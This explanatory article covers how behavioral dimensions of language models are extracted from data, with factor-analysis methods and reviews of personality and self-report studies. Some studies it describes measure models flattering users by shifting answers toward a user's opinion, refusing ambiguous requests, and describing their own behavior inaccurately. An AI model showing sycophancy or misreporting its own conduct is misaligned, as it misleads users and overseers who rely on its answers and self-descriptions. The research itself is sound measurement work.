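# Finding the behavioral dimensions of AI models from data instead of from human trait lists

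## What a behavioral dimension is and how one is extracted from data

A behavioral dimension, or axis, is a scale that summarizes many behaviors that vary together across AI models. Psychologists use such scales to describe people. For example, someone who talks a lot also tends to be assertive and active, so a single extraversion score can summarize many observations. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, want similar summaries because models have hundreds of behaviors, and comparing eighty models on each one is impractical.

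Suppose a user says that one model is "warmer" than another. A researcher can investigate this top-down or bottom-up. In the top-down approach, the researcher starts with a dimension chosen before seeing any data, such as agreeableness, then gives both models an agreeableness questionnaire or has judges rate their replies for it, and compares the scores. In the bottom-up approach, the researcher first collects material, perhaps ten thousand replies from many models, and counts many features of it, such as thanks, praise, apologies, exclamation marks and uses of "we". The researcher then looks for counts that vary together across models. If thanks, praise and "we" do, their shared variation is a dimension, and the researcher only then has to decide whether "warmth" is the right word for it.

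The bottom-up route can also show that a user's word, such as "warm", covers more than one pattern of behavior. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analyzed the records of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use software tools. They found that two kinds of language most people would call warm belonged to different groups of features. Polite words and the pronoun "we" rose and fell together across models, while words of positive emotion went with features typical of models that narrate their own checking ("let me check").

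### The human frameworks, and where the Big Five came from

Top-down studies of models mostly borrow their dimensions from psychology. The Big Five describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. HEXACO, a rival model by Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee, has six dimensions, including honesty-humility. Schwartz's theory of basic human values covers what people consider important in life. Ye, Zhang and colleagues class it as theory-driven in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), meaning that the theorist set up the system first and checked it against data later. AI developers also have their own lists. Anthropic aims for its Claude models to be "helpful, honest, harmless", and VentureBeat's *Anthropic just analyzed 700,000 Claude conversations* reported the company's finding that Claude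 largely meets this aim.

The Big Five began as a bottom-up result. Lewis Goldberg's *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (1993) traces it to Francis Galton's idea that the most important differences between people become single words in the language. On that assumption, a dictionary is a list of candidate traits. In a study published in 1934, L. L. Thurstone gave 1,300 raters a list of 60 adjectives and had each of them underline the ones they would use to describe someone they knew well. Five factors were enough to account for the correlations among the adjectives. Raymond Cattell later reduced about 4,500 trait words to 35 variables and believed he had found at least a dozen factors in them, but when other psychologists analyzed his variables, only five turned up reliably.

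A researcher who gives a chatbot a Big Five questionnaire is applying, top-down, axes that earlier researchers found bottom-up in the way people describe people. The dispute between the two approaches is largely about whose data to analyze. Even for humans, human data have not produced a single set of axes. Saucier and Goldberg list several structures that deserve comparison with the Big Five, including some with one, two or three very broad factors, a different set of five from Italian and Hungarian studies, and a set of seven from Hebrew and Philippine studies.

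### From raw material to a table

Bottom-up studies of models follow much the same steps whatever evidence they use. The researcher chooses material, turns it into features (single measured properties, such as the share of steps that state a plan), and arranges them in a table with one row for each thing under study and one column for each feature. A statistical method then reduces the columns to a few axes. The researcher decides how many axes to keep, rotates them to make them easier to interpret, names them and tests them. Every step involves a choice that the data don't determine.

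The choice of material determines the kind of evidence. Psychologists distinguish self-reports (what a person says about themselves), observers' reports (what others say about the person) and behavioral records (what the person did). For a model, questionnaires provide self-reports, transcript ratings by a second model (an LLM judge) provide observers' reports, and logs of real work provide behavioral records. Each kind of evidence can be used in either a top-down or a bottom-up study. For example, in *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected behavioral evidence by recording what models chose, advised and did in 3,200 situations. The study was still top-down, because they wrote the situations around 20 patterns taken from human inventories and so set the dimensions before any model answered.

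The share of variance a dimension explains also depends on how varied the sample is. In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors* (Peabody and Goldberg, 1989), students rated acquaintances on 57 pairs of opposed adjectives. The Agreeableness factor accounted for 13 percent of the variance among people the students liked and 11 percent among people they disliked, but 23 percent when the two groups were pooled, even though the traits and raters were the same. By the same reasoning, a researcher who samples only polished commercial chatbots should expect warmth to account for less of the variance than one who includes some rude models.

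Ready-made categories enter most easily when researchers turn material into features. Zhao and colleagues began with 318 features, all based on existing categories rather than derived from the agents' records. They built 211 from a taxonomy that sorts what an agent does into ten groups, such as planning, reasoning and executing. The other 107 came from LIWC-22, a dictionary that assigns English words to categories such as politeness and certainty. A model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled the agents' steps. In a check of 56 steps, its agreement with a human annotator was weak, with a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was only 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the groups on which the study's two action-based axes mainly rest. Random labeling errors would only add noise, but if the model mistook a certain style of writing for planning, the axis would include that mistake,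 and 56 steps are too few to tell which happened.

Researchers also throw features away. Zhao and colleagues first used a regression to subtract the effects of the task and of the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), and then kept a feature only if it passed three thresholds:

- It had to be stable within a task, with a reliability of at least 0.7 between random halves of a model's runs.
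- It had to carry over between tasks, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
- At least 10 percent of its variance had to lie between models.

The filter kept 79 of the 318 features. It suits the purpose of finding lasting traits of models, but it means that no axis could have come from behavior that models adapt to the task.

### Models, conversations and personas

The rows of the table are the units of variation, meaning the things whose differences the analysis summarizes. They can be models, single conversations, or personas, which are the characters one model takes on under different instructions. An axis that separates conversations may not separate models. Suppose every model responds gently when a user mentions a death in the family and briskly when a user pastes in code. A table of conversations will show a strong axis from gentle to brisk, but the models' averages on it may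 be identical.

Anthropic's analysis of Claude's conversations found something similar. One of its axes runs from Warmth to Rigor. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both lean toward Rigor, while Claude leans strongly toward Warmth in Arabic and toward Rigor in English. The direction of the lean therefore differs between these two languages but not between these two models.

The 693 test subjects that Ye and colleagues report are 33 models, each run under 21 prompts that steer it toward particular values. An axis extracted from such a table may describe the prompts' effect on any model as much as the differences between models. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over each model's runs, so that each row was a model. But averaging hides the variation between runs of the same model, which made up 51 percent of the variance even for the pronoun "we", the feature that separated the models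 best among those that passed the filter.

### Principal components, with four features

The oldest method for reducing the table is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds weighted sums of the features that capture as much variance as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, set out the mathematics. Researchers usually begin by rescaling every feature to mean 0 and variance 1. This is a decision as well, since without it a feature measured in large units, such as words per reply, would swamp one measured in small units. Let R be the table of correlations among the p rescaled features. PCA looks for a list of weights a, with squares that add up to 1, for which the variance of the weighted sum, aᵀRa, is as large as possible. The solution satisfies

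Ra = λa

which makes a an eigenvector of R and λ its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is the variance along the new axis. The next component is the best weighted sum among those uncorrelated with the ones already found, and so on. All p eigenvalues together add up to p, so the share of variance on one axis is λ/p. The sign of an axis is arbitrary: a warmth axis and a coldness axis are the same axis.

Suppose a researcher measures four features in the replies of many models: hedging, warnings, praise and exclamation marks. Hedging and warnings correlate 0.8, praise and exclamation marks correlate 0.8, and every other correlation is 0. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Two axes, which could be called "caution" and "warmth", therefore account for (1.8 + 1.8)/4, or 90 percent, of the variance, and the researcher can drop the other two and lose little information.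 The same pair of axes rotated by 45 degrees fits the data exactly as well. The table gives the loadings, which here are the correlations between each feature and each axis.

| Feature | Caution | Warmth | Turned axis A | Turned axis B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0.95 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Warnings | 0.95 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Praise | 0 | 0.95 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | 0.95 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

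Axis A measures how much comment of any kind a model adds to its answer, and axis B measures whether that comment is worried or cheerful. Each axis has a variance of 1.8, as caution and warmth do, and the two pairs contain the same information about every model. The data determine the plane in which the axes lie, but not their direction within it.

Eigenvalues are rarely equal in real data, so PCA will nearly always settle on one pair of axes, but a trivial difference can determine which pair. If the four correlations that were 0 become 0.05, which could easily happen by chance, the eigenvalues become 1.9, 1.7, 0.2 and 0.2, and PCA returns the turned axes A and B instead of caution and warmth. A researcher who named the raw components would then describe the models differently because of correlations too small to notice.

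### Factor analysis and rotation

Factor analysis starts from a model of where the correlations come from. It supposes that a few unobserved factors produce them and that each feature also has some variance of its own:

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Λ is the table of loadings, with one row per feature and one column per factor, and Ψ has each feature's unique variance on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the four-feature example, loadings of 0.89 and unique variances of 0.2 reproduce R, apart from rounding. Multiplying 0.89 by 0.89 gives the correlation of 0.8, and adding the unique variance of 0.2 gives the 1 on the diagonal. The two factors account for 80 percent of the variance, while two principal components account for 90 percent, because PCA does not separate out each feature's unique variance. Many writers use "factor" for both factors and principal components. Ye and colleagues used PCA to compute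 their five-factor value system, and Peabody and Goldberg also used principal components.

Rotation means turning the axes within the space they span. In the notation above, it multiplies Λ by a matrix T for which TTᵀ is the identity. Then (ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, so the rotated loadings reproduce the correlations as well as the original ones, and choosing between them requires another criterion. The most popular is varimax, which maximizes the variance of the squared loadings on each axis and so tends to produce loadings that are either large or near zero. The squared loadings are 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0 on the caution axis, but all four are 0.45 on axis A. Varimax therefore yields the caution and warmth axes. It also does so in the version with stray correlations of 0.05, though the loadings may differ by a few hundredths.

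That preference is sensible because axes of this sort are easier to read, but it is only a preference about readability. In human personality research, the choice of axes changes which factor a trait belongs to. Warmth belongs to Extraversion in the NEO Personality Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, but to Agreeableness in models derived from trait words. In Peabody and Goldberg's data, "warm–cold" was the scale most closely tied to Agreeableness. Goldberg attributes the difference to a systematic rotation of the same two axes. He compares this to early map-making, where any set of perpendicular coordinates could describe the globe with equal precision and cartographers had to agree on one. Peabody and Goldberg also found that many traits lay between the factors in a roughly circular arrangement instead of clustering around them. Without changing any ratings, they rotated the three largest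 factors into general evaluation, tight versus loose, and assertive versus unassertive.

The choice of features also affects where the axes fall, because varimax tends to place an axis near a dense cluster of features. If a researcher added a dozen measures of anxious friendliness, a blend of hedging and praise, to the four-feature table, they would pull an axis toward that blend. Peabody and Goldberg considered the selection of variables by far the most important influence on any factor structure. Goldberg points out that rating more people does not remove this influence. Sampling more models would not remove it either.

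### How many axes to keep

A common rule is to keep enough components to cover 70 percent of the variance, a cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima call subjective. Parallel analysis is stricter and compares the real table's eigenvalues with those of random tables that have the same number of rows and columns. Even in random data, the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 in a finite sample because some columns correlate by chance. The researcher therefore keeps a factor only while its eigenvalue exceeds the one in the same position from the random tables. Zhao and colleagues ran 500 such simulations and required each factor's eigenvalue to exceed the 95th percentile of the simulated values. They analyzed actions and language separately, keeping two factors that covered 78 percent of the variance in actions and four that covered 71 percent of the variance in language.

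The number of axes rotated often makes more difference than the rotation criterion. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that adding just one more can make the rotated axes look quite different. John Digman, a psychologist who for years believed that child personality had ten or more factors, saw this when he prepared classic data sets for a course in 1978. When he rotated six or more factors, the results from different studies did not correspond. When he rotated five, they matched strikingly well, and he gave up his own model.

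Judging whether factors "match" takes a measure, and the usual one is Tucker's congruence coefficient. For two lists of loadings a and b on the same features it is

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² Σbᵢ²)

which is the cosine of the angle between them. By convention 0.95 or more means that the factors are the same and 0.85 to 0.94 that they are similar. Zhao and colleagues reran their whole analysis twelve times, leaving out one type of task each time. The two action factors came back with an average congruence of 0.99. The smallest language factor, made up mostly of negations and words such as "always", fell to 0.61 without the software engineering tasks. Human factors can be less steady than the convention asks for: across Peabody and Goldberg's seven data sets the average congruence was about 0.75.

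Two studies can find the same thing and still have a low congruence. In the four-feature example, Caution and turned axis A come from the same plane and the same data, but their congruence is only 0.71. Before concluding that two sets of axes disagree, a researcher should turn one set to match the other as closely as possible.

Clustering produces groups, though it is sometimes mistaken for a way of finding dimensions. Clustering the four features would put hedging with warnings and praise with exclamation marks. Clustering the models might produce a "cautious" group and a "warm" group. A method required to produce two groups will do so even if the models are spread evenly, with no gap between them. Group membership also doesn't show how cautious or warm a model is. Anthropic both grouped values and extracted dimensions in its study of 309,815 Claude conversations. According to The Decoder,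 the company sorted 3,307 value terms into 339 broader values, then analyzed which of these occurred together, which led to four axes.

### Testing an axis

Once the axes are extracted, the researcher names each one by looking for a word that covers the features with the largest loadings. Zhao and colleagues used the name Responsible for their factor of "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", and then matched it with Agreeableness in the Big Five. Another team might well have called it warmth. The tests that follow apply to the scores, so the choice of name does not affect them.

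Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A common check is to divide the material randomly into halves, score each half and correlate the scores. Within one kind of setting, Liu and colleagues found a high average correlation of 0.93 between halves of their situations. When the same model moved between choosing for itself, advising a user and carrying out a task, its profiles correlated 0.76 on average and only 0.37 in one comparison. A score can therefore be very reliable and still describe only the setting where it was measured. Reliability also does not establish measurement invariance, meaning that the instrument measures the same thing in the same way in every model.

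Convergent validity is agreement with a different measure of the same thing. For models, the evidence for it is poor wherever one of the measures is a self-report. Liu and colleagues found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between what models reported about themselves and how they behaved on the same pattern. In the agent records, the factor that Zhao and colleagues called Energetic correlated 0.07 with self-reported extraversion, and Responsible correlated 0.20 with self-reported agreeableness in the wrong direction. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero, whereas the usual figure for people is about 0.30. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models' self-reports have little to do with their behavior, and the gap in Liu's data also suggests this. But we can't tell from a low correlation which measure is at fault, and in the agent study, pairing the factors with Big Five traits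 required a judgment about what the factors mean.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later decisions or outcomes. Ye and colleagues test whether models' value scores predict which of two models will do better on a safety benchmark. The agent study has a weaker version of this test. Models with higher planning scores succeeded more often at their tasks, with a correlation of 0.38, but the planning scores and success rates came from the same runs, so the correlation doesn't show whether the planning score would predict success on new work.

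## Questionnaires: human inventories and one written for models

A questionnaire is the quickest way to fill a table of features, because a model can answer hundreds of items in a few minutes and every answer is already a number. In inventories written for people, a typical item is a statement such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", which the model rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The score on a trait is the average of the answers to its items, after reversing the answers to items that describe the opposite of the trait.

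### The case for human inventories

The best argument for this top-down method is that its results are repeatable. A model that answers the same inventory twice gives much the same profile, and different models give recognizably different ones. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models with two Big Five inventories. According to the summary in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), over more than half a million answers, the largest instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) showed convergent correlations of about 0.80 to 0.90. Serapio-García and colleagues also prompted models to take on particular personalities, and the text these models wrote shifted in the expected direction.

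That last result links questionnaire scores to behavior only through the prompt. A prompt that tells a model to be talkative can both raise its extraversion score and lengthen its posts, but it doesn't follow that the extraversion scores of two unprompted models predict which will write more.

The profiles also depend on conditions that have little to do with personality. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave a Big Five inventory to six small models at 21 settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice. Higher temperatures went with higher extraversion (a correlation of 0.50) and lower neuroticism (−0.59), while the other three traits did not change significantly. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares two wordings of the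 same instructions. GPT-5.4's scores changed little between them, and other models' changed more. The two sets of answers came from different periods, so model updates may explain part of the shift. The models' answers overlapped most with people's on extraversion. On the other four traits, they were generally higher and less spread out than people's.

Google researchers have found a stronger way to use human inventories. In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) take statements from established questionnaires, such as "I am quick to express an opinion", and reword each as a tendency in giving advice. A language model then turns each tendency into a situational judgment test, a short realistic scene with two possible actions, one that expresses the trait and one that goes against it. Three annotators check each scene. The model under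 test responds in its own words, and an LLM judge decides which action the response favors. For comparison, ten people from a pool of 550 choose an action in each scene.

The team tested 25 models on four traits. When all ten people chose the same action, the largest models nearly always favored it too. When the consensus fell below 90 percent, the largest models' agreement with the majority levelled off in the low to mid 80s, and models with fewer than 25 billion parameters were often near chance. The scenes that divided people are the most useful for telling models apart, because every model still favored one side with high confidence and leading models differed on which side.

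The design is still top-down, but it records advice instead of self-description. Because each scene was based on a questionnaire statement, Taubenfeld and colleagues could also compare the models' advice directly with their self-descriptions. The two often differed. For instance, models frequently rated themselves low on impulsiveness but then leaned toward the impulsive action.

### Whether the human factors reappear

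Averaging the items of a conscientiousness scale makes sense for people because their answers to those items are correlated. Anyone who gives the scale to a model assumes that the same construct exists in the model, and the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) argues that researchers must test this assumption explicitly.

The usual test is confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor, sets the other loadings to zero, and finds the remaining values that best reproduce the observed correlations. Fit indices measure how closely the model reproduces them. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that does no better than assuming the items are unrelated; researchers usually want at least 0.90. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is 0 for a perfect fit, and researchers usually accept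 values up to about 0.08.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, applied the test to answers from 365 people and about 400 sets of answers from each of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The people and models completed the 60-item HEXACO inventory and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. The six HEXACO factors fit the human answers only moderately (CFI 0.75, RMSEA 0.07), but a follow-up exploratory analysis grouped most items under their expected factors.

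The models did far worse. GPT-3.5's answers produced correlations above 1 between factors, which are impossible, and the procedure never reached a solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark-trait scale, the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had too little shared variance to justify looking for factors. When Peereboom and colleagues explored these two models' HEXACO answers without fixing the factor structure in advance, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreement counts against the trait. A general tendency to agree could produce such a factor whatever the items were about.

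GPT-3.5's scores on sadistic cruelty and "entitlement rage" correlated at about 0.4 with honesty and humility, whereas in people the same correlations were clearly negative (−0.33 and −0.37). Its average scores on both scales were higher than people's, which would look alarming without those correlations.

The rows of these tables were repeated runs of one model, so they differed only because of random sampling. Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population of respondents, but they acknowledge that a model may be more like a single person. We wouldn't expect to recover six personality factors by giving one person the same test 400 times. The study is good evidence that the variation within these models lacks the human structure, but it leaves open whether the differences between models have it.

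Sühr, Dorner and colleagues make a similar case against Big Five inventories in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). According to Contreras's summary of a workshop paper, the same team gave one such inventory to three models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, a bias of up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. Their answers lacked the blocks of correlated items that mark the five factors in human data. Fit was far below acceptable levels even where Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a scale's items go together, looked good.

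### Whether self-report matches behavior

A scale with the wrong factor structure could still predict something useful. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, checked this with 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, and then did tasks adapted from experiments on people:

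- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones cost them.
- For social bias, it matched names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and stated its confidence twice, which showed whether its confidence fit its accuracy and whether it stayed the same on review.
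- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion attached.

Han and colleagues used research on people to set an expected direction for the association between each trait and task. For example, extraverts take more risks. About 24 percent of the associations in the models were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those matched the human direction, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model, at 82 percent, was clearly above chance. When the researchers prompted models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but sycophancy barely changed (0.03).

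The study counts a self-report as matching behavior only if the two are related in the same direction as in humans, which is a strict standard. If models that call themselves agreeable were consistently less sycophantic, their self-reports would predict behavior, but the study would count this as a mismatch. The analysis also had little variation in it, because Han and colleagues fitted it separately for each model and so compared only different prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. They also found that instruction tuning reduces variability in Big Five answers by 40 percent, which leaves less variation to correlate with behavior.

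Studies that compare different models avoid this problem and still find the gap, both in Google's scenes and in the agent records that Zhao and colleagues analyzed. But all of these studies used human traits, so the gap is ambiguous, as Contreras points out. Models' self-descriptions may be uninformative, or the Big Five may be the wrong set of traits for describing models.

### Letting human items choose their own axis

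One response is to keep the human items but ignore the traits they were meant to measure. In *The Pinocchio Dimension*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models from 16 providers. Three psychologists selected the questionnaires, which cover personality, anxiety, emotion regulation, inner speech, mindfulness, moral and political attitudes, and well-being. The models answered as themselves, one item at a time.

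The researchers then reduced the answers in two stages. First, they extracted the first factor of each questionnaire from a table of models by items, using PCA instead of factor analysis when there were at least as many items as models with complete answers. This gave every model one score per questionnaire, regardless of the official scoring key. They then ran PCA on the table of 50 models by 45 scores. The first component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance in these scores and the second for 12.0 percent. Their shares of the variance in the original answers would be smaller, because the first stage had already dropped everything outside each questionnaire's first factor.

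One end of the component consisted of questionnaires about overwhelming emotions, bodily awareness, mental imagery and empathy. The other end consisted mostly of items about impulsiveness and reactions to reward and criticism. Plisiecki and colleagues read this as a contrast between models that present themselves as having inner experience and models that present themselves as systems that react. They named the axis after Pinocchio and stress that a high score is not evidence of consciousness. Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, scored highest and GPT-5.4 Pro lowest. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were nearly 12 units apart on a range of about 19, which the researchers take as a sign that the later stages of training largely determine a model's position.

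If the axis is real, it matters for every top-down study, because one model could score higher than another on neuroticism mainly by treating statements about feelings as applying to itself.

To test their reading, Plisiecki and colleagues had the same models answer as a typical human would. For each item, they divided the variance between models under the neutral prompt by the variance under the human prompt. A high ratio means the models' answers varied more when describing themselves than when describing a typical human. Items about picturing a scene or hearing an inner voice had high ratios, as expected, but so did "Is persistent, works until the task is finished". The human prompt also reduced variance by about 61 percent on average, so a high ratio alone doesn't show that an item is about experience. Items with higher ratios tended to lose more of their loading on their questionnaire's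 first factor under the human prompt, but the correlation was modest (−0.215).

For a revised version, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six scales, including inner-life content, observable behavior and social desirability. The ratings only partly supported the inner-life reading, and social desirability was more closely related to the axis. The researchers have since retitled the paper *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*.

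The "reacting" end of the axis may also have a simpler explanation. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, which measure sensitivity to punishment and reward. Some of them openly describe feelings, such as "When good things happen to me, it affects me strongly", which correlates −0.64 with the axis. The standard BIS/BAS form numbers its answers from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me", the reverse of most questionnaires. Unless the researchers recoded these answers, the models that scored high on the axis were agreeing with these items too. The axis would then run from models that accept statements about human life as true of themselves to models that reject them. Plisiecki and colleagues argue against a general habit of agreeing because the high-scoring models stand out specifically on items with high variance ratios, but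 this doesn't establish whether the BIS/BAS answers were recoded.

The choice of questionnaires shaped the result even without the official scoring keys. Every questionnaire had equal weight in the second stage, and several measure anxiety, distress or trouble controlling emotions. A set with more questionnaires on political attitudes and fewer on distress could have produced a different first component.

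### An inventory written for models

Contreras replaced the human items altogether, starting from 12 behaviors that research on AI safety and evaluation describes as varying between models, including sycophancy, refusal, hedging, verbosity, apologizing and warmth. For each behavior, Contreras wrote 20 statements and 5 scenarios with four possible replies each, for a total of 240 statements and 60 scenarios. One statement is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Contreras avoided words for feelings, such as "enjoy", and wrote items about tendencies that an observer could check.

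Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras ran the factor analysis on only the 240 statements, using the first 15 runs to find factors and the other 15 to check them. Repeated runs of one model are not independent, so Contreras gave each run a weight of 1/15, which made the effective sample 25 models. The analysis produced five factors. Contreras kept the 100 items that loaded at least 0.40 on one factor and less than 0.30 on every other. The factors matched closely across the two halves of the runs, with a Tucker congruence of at least 0.957 for each.

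To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on all five factors, but no judge rated models from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the replies in the same way. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

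| Factor | What a high scorer claims | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts, structures, engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
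| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles, offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges largely agreed about how the models behave, but the models' own descriptions of their behavior had almost no relation to what people saw. Agreement between the two averaged 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18), so even moderate average agreement is unlikely.

Noisy ratings can hide a real relationship, and Contreras checked how much they could hide. If r₁ is the reliability of the self-report scores and r₂ that of the human ratings, the highest correlation one can expect to observe is

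r_max = √(r₁r₂)

The human ratings of the models had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, which limits the highest correlation that could be observed to between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the factor. Dividing each observed correlation by this ceiling estimates what it would be with perfect measurement. For four of the five factors, the corrected correlation is still between −0.18 and 0.26.

The mismatch between models' self-ratings and people's ratings is most striking for guardedness, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick's self-rating was slightly below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-rating was about two standard deviations below average, while people rated it slightly above average.

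However, the guardedness result depends on which prompts are included. Only four of the 20 prompts were meant to bring out caution, and on those four the correlation between self-report and human ratings is 0.35, compared with −0.14 across all 20. A self-report of caution with ambiguous requests doesn't describe how a model will respond to other prompts, such as a request for a restaurant recommendation. With six to nine ratings per model, the 0.35 estimate is too noisy to rely on (its interval runs from −0.05 to 0.62), but it is a reason to repeat the test with more such prompts before concluding that models' self-reports of caution are inaccurate.

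### Verbosity and responsiveness

Self-report and human ratings show some agreement only on the Verbosity factor, where their correlation is 0.40, or 71 percent of its ceiling. The confidence interval includes zero, but when Contreras compared the models within each prompt, the correlation was positive for 13 of the 20 prompts and the average correlation differed reliably from zero.

The models' self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote. It correlated 0.35 with the number of offers to do more, which fits the scale's content, since most of its statements are about disclaimers, preambles and closing offers. People's ratings of verbosity correlated with both word count (0.44) and disclaimers (0.41). Contreras suggests that elaboration is less morally loaded in training than caution, and that models therefore have less reason to describe themselves in an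 approved way. Ease of observation can't be the whole explanation, since people could observe guardedness at least as well.

On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings and 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who validated the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have concluded that it works. Longer or more heavily formatted replies do not explain the difference, because the correlation with the judges was 0.67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Training may give the judges and the tested models a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which could explain the difference.

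The evidence for such a shared bias is weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for tests on five factors. Contreras also considered whether a single trait could explain the self-reports, the judges' ratings and the human ratings. If so, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, or about 0.3. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the difference could be chance. An earlier version of the paper made a stronger claim, but its scores mistakenly mixed items that ran in opposite directions, and correcting this error left the result only suggestive.

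### The choices inside the instrument

Contreras calls the factor structure bottom-up, and the factors did regroup the items. Responsiveness, for example, draws on 11 of the 12 starting behaviors. But those 12 behaviors came from published research, so a tendency that nobody had written about would have had no items and could not have become a factor. Two of the factors, verbosity and guardedness, are also close to the starting behaviors "verbosity/elaboration" and "refusal sensitivity".

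Contreras also used judgment to choose the number of factors. The preregistered plan relied on parallel analysis, which suggested 19 factors. Contreras considered most of them too small to be meaningful and instead compared solutions with five to nine factors on fit, stability and ease of interpretation. The five-factor solution did best, but five was the smallest number compared, so the study doesn't show that five is better than three or four. The 19 may be an overestimate, because parallel analysis compared the data with random tables of 375 independent rows. The real table's 375 rows came from only 25 models, with 15 rows each, so the random tables set a lower threshold for keeping factors than 25 models would justify.

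Confirmatory fit was poor. CFI was 0.528 when each item could load on only one factor and 0.646 when items could also load on others, still far from 0.90. Contreras notes that CFI tends to fall as scales get longer, and a version with six items per factor reached 0.813. The five factors are stable, but together they explain 31.2 percent of the variance in answers to the 240 statements and leave out a good deal of structure.

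The argument for the factors therefore rests on replication. The congruence of at least 0.957 compares different runs of the same 25 models, so it shows that these models answer consistently, but not whether new models would yield the same factors. A harder test left out one developer at a time. Most factors held up well, but verbosity, the only factor with a notable link to human ratings, depended most on a single company's models, and its congruence fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models.

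A more basic problem is that the models' self-reports depended on how the questions were asked. The scenarios covered the same 12 behaviors as the statements, but asked a model to pick the reply it would be most likely to give. The two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models, with a mean correlation of −0.067. Contreras tested only the statements against the models' actual behavior, so we don't know whether the scenario answers would have matched it more closely.

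The study weakens the idea that human vocabulary alone causes the gap, because the gap persists with items about behaviors that models are known to show. We can't determine from it how much human vocabulary contributes. The models also filled in a 44-item Big Five inventory, but the raters did not score the models' replies on the Big Five, so there is no equivalent correlation to compare with 0.09. It is also uncertain whether the new factors differ from the Big Five traits. The largest correlation between the two sets was 0.53, for boldness and extraversion, which is not significant with 25 models after correction for 25 comparisons.

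### What internal consistency measures

All five scales have a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.930, which psychologists would consider excellent. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation r between them, alpha is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A scale can easily reach a high alpha because it is long or because its items repeat one idea in different words. Ten items that correlate 0.3 on average give an alpha of 0.81, and thirty items with the same average correlation give 0.93. Responsiveness has 29 items, so its alpha of 0.972 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.54.

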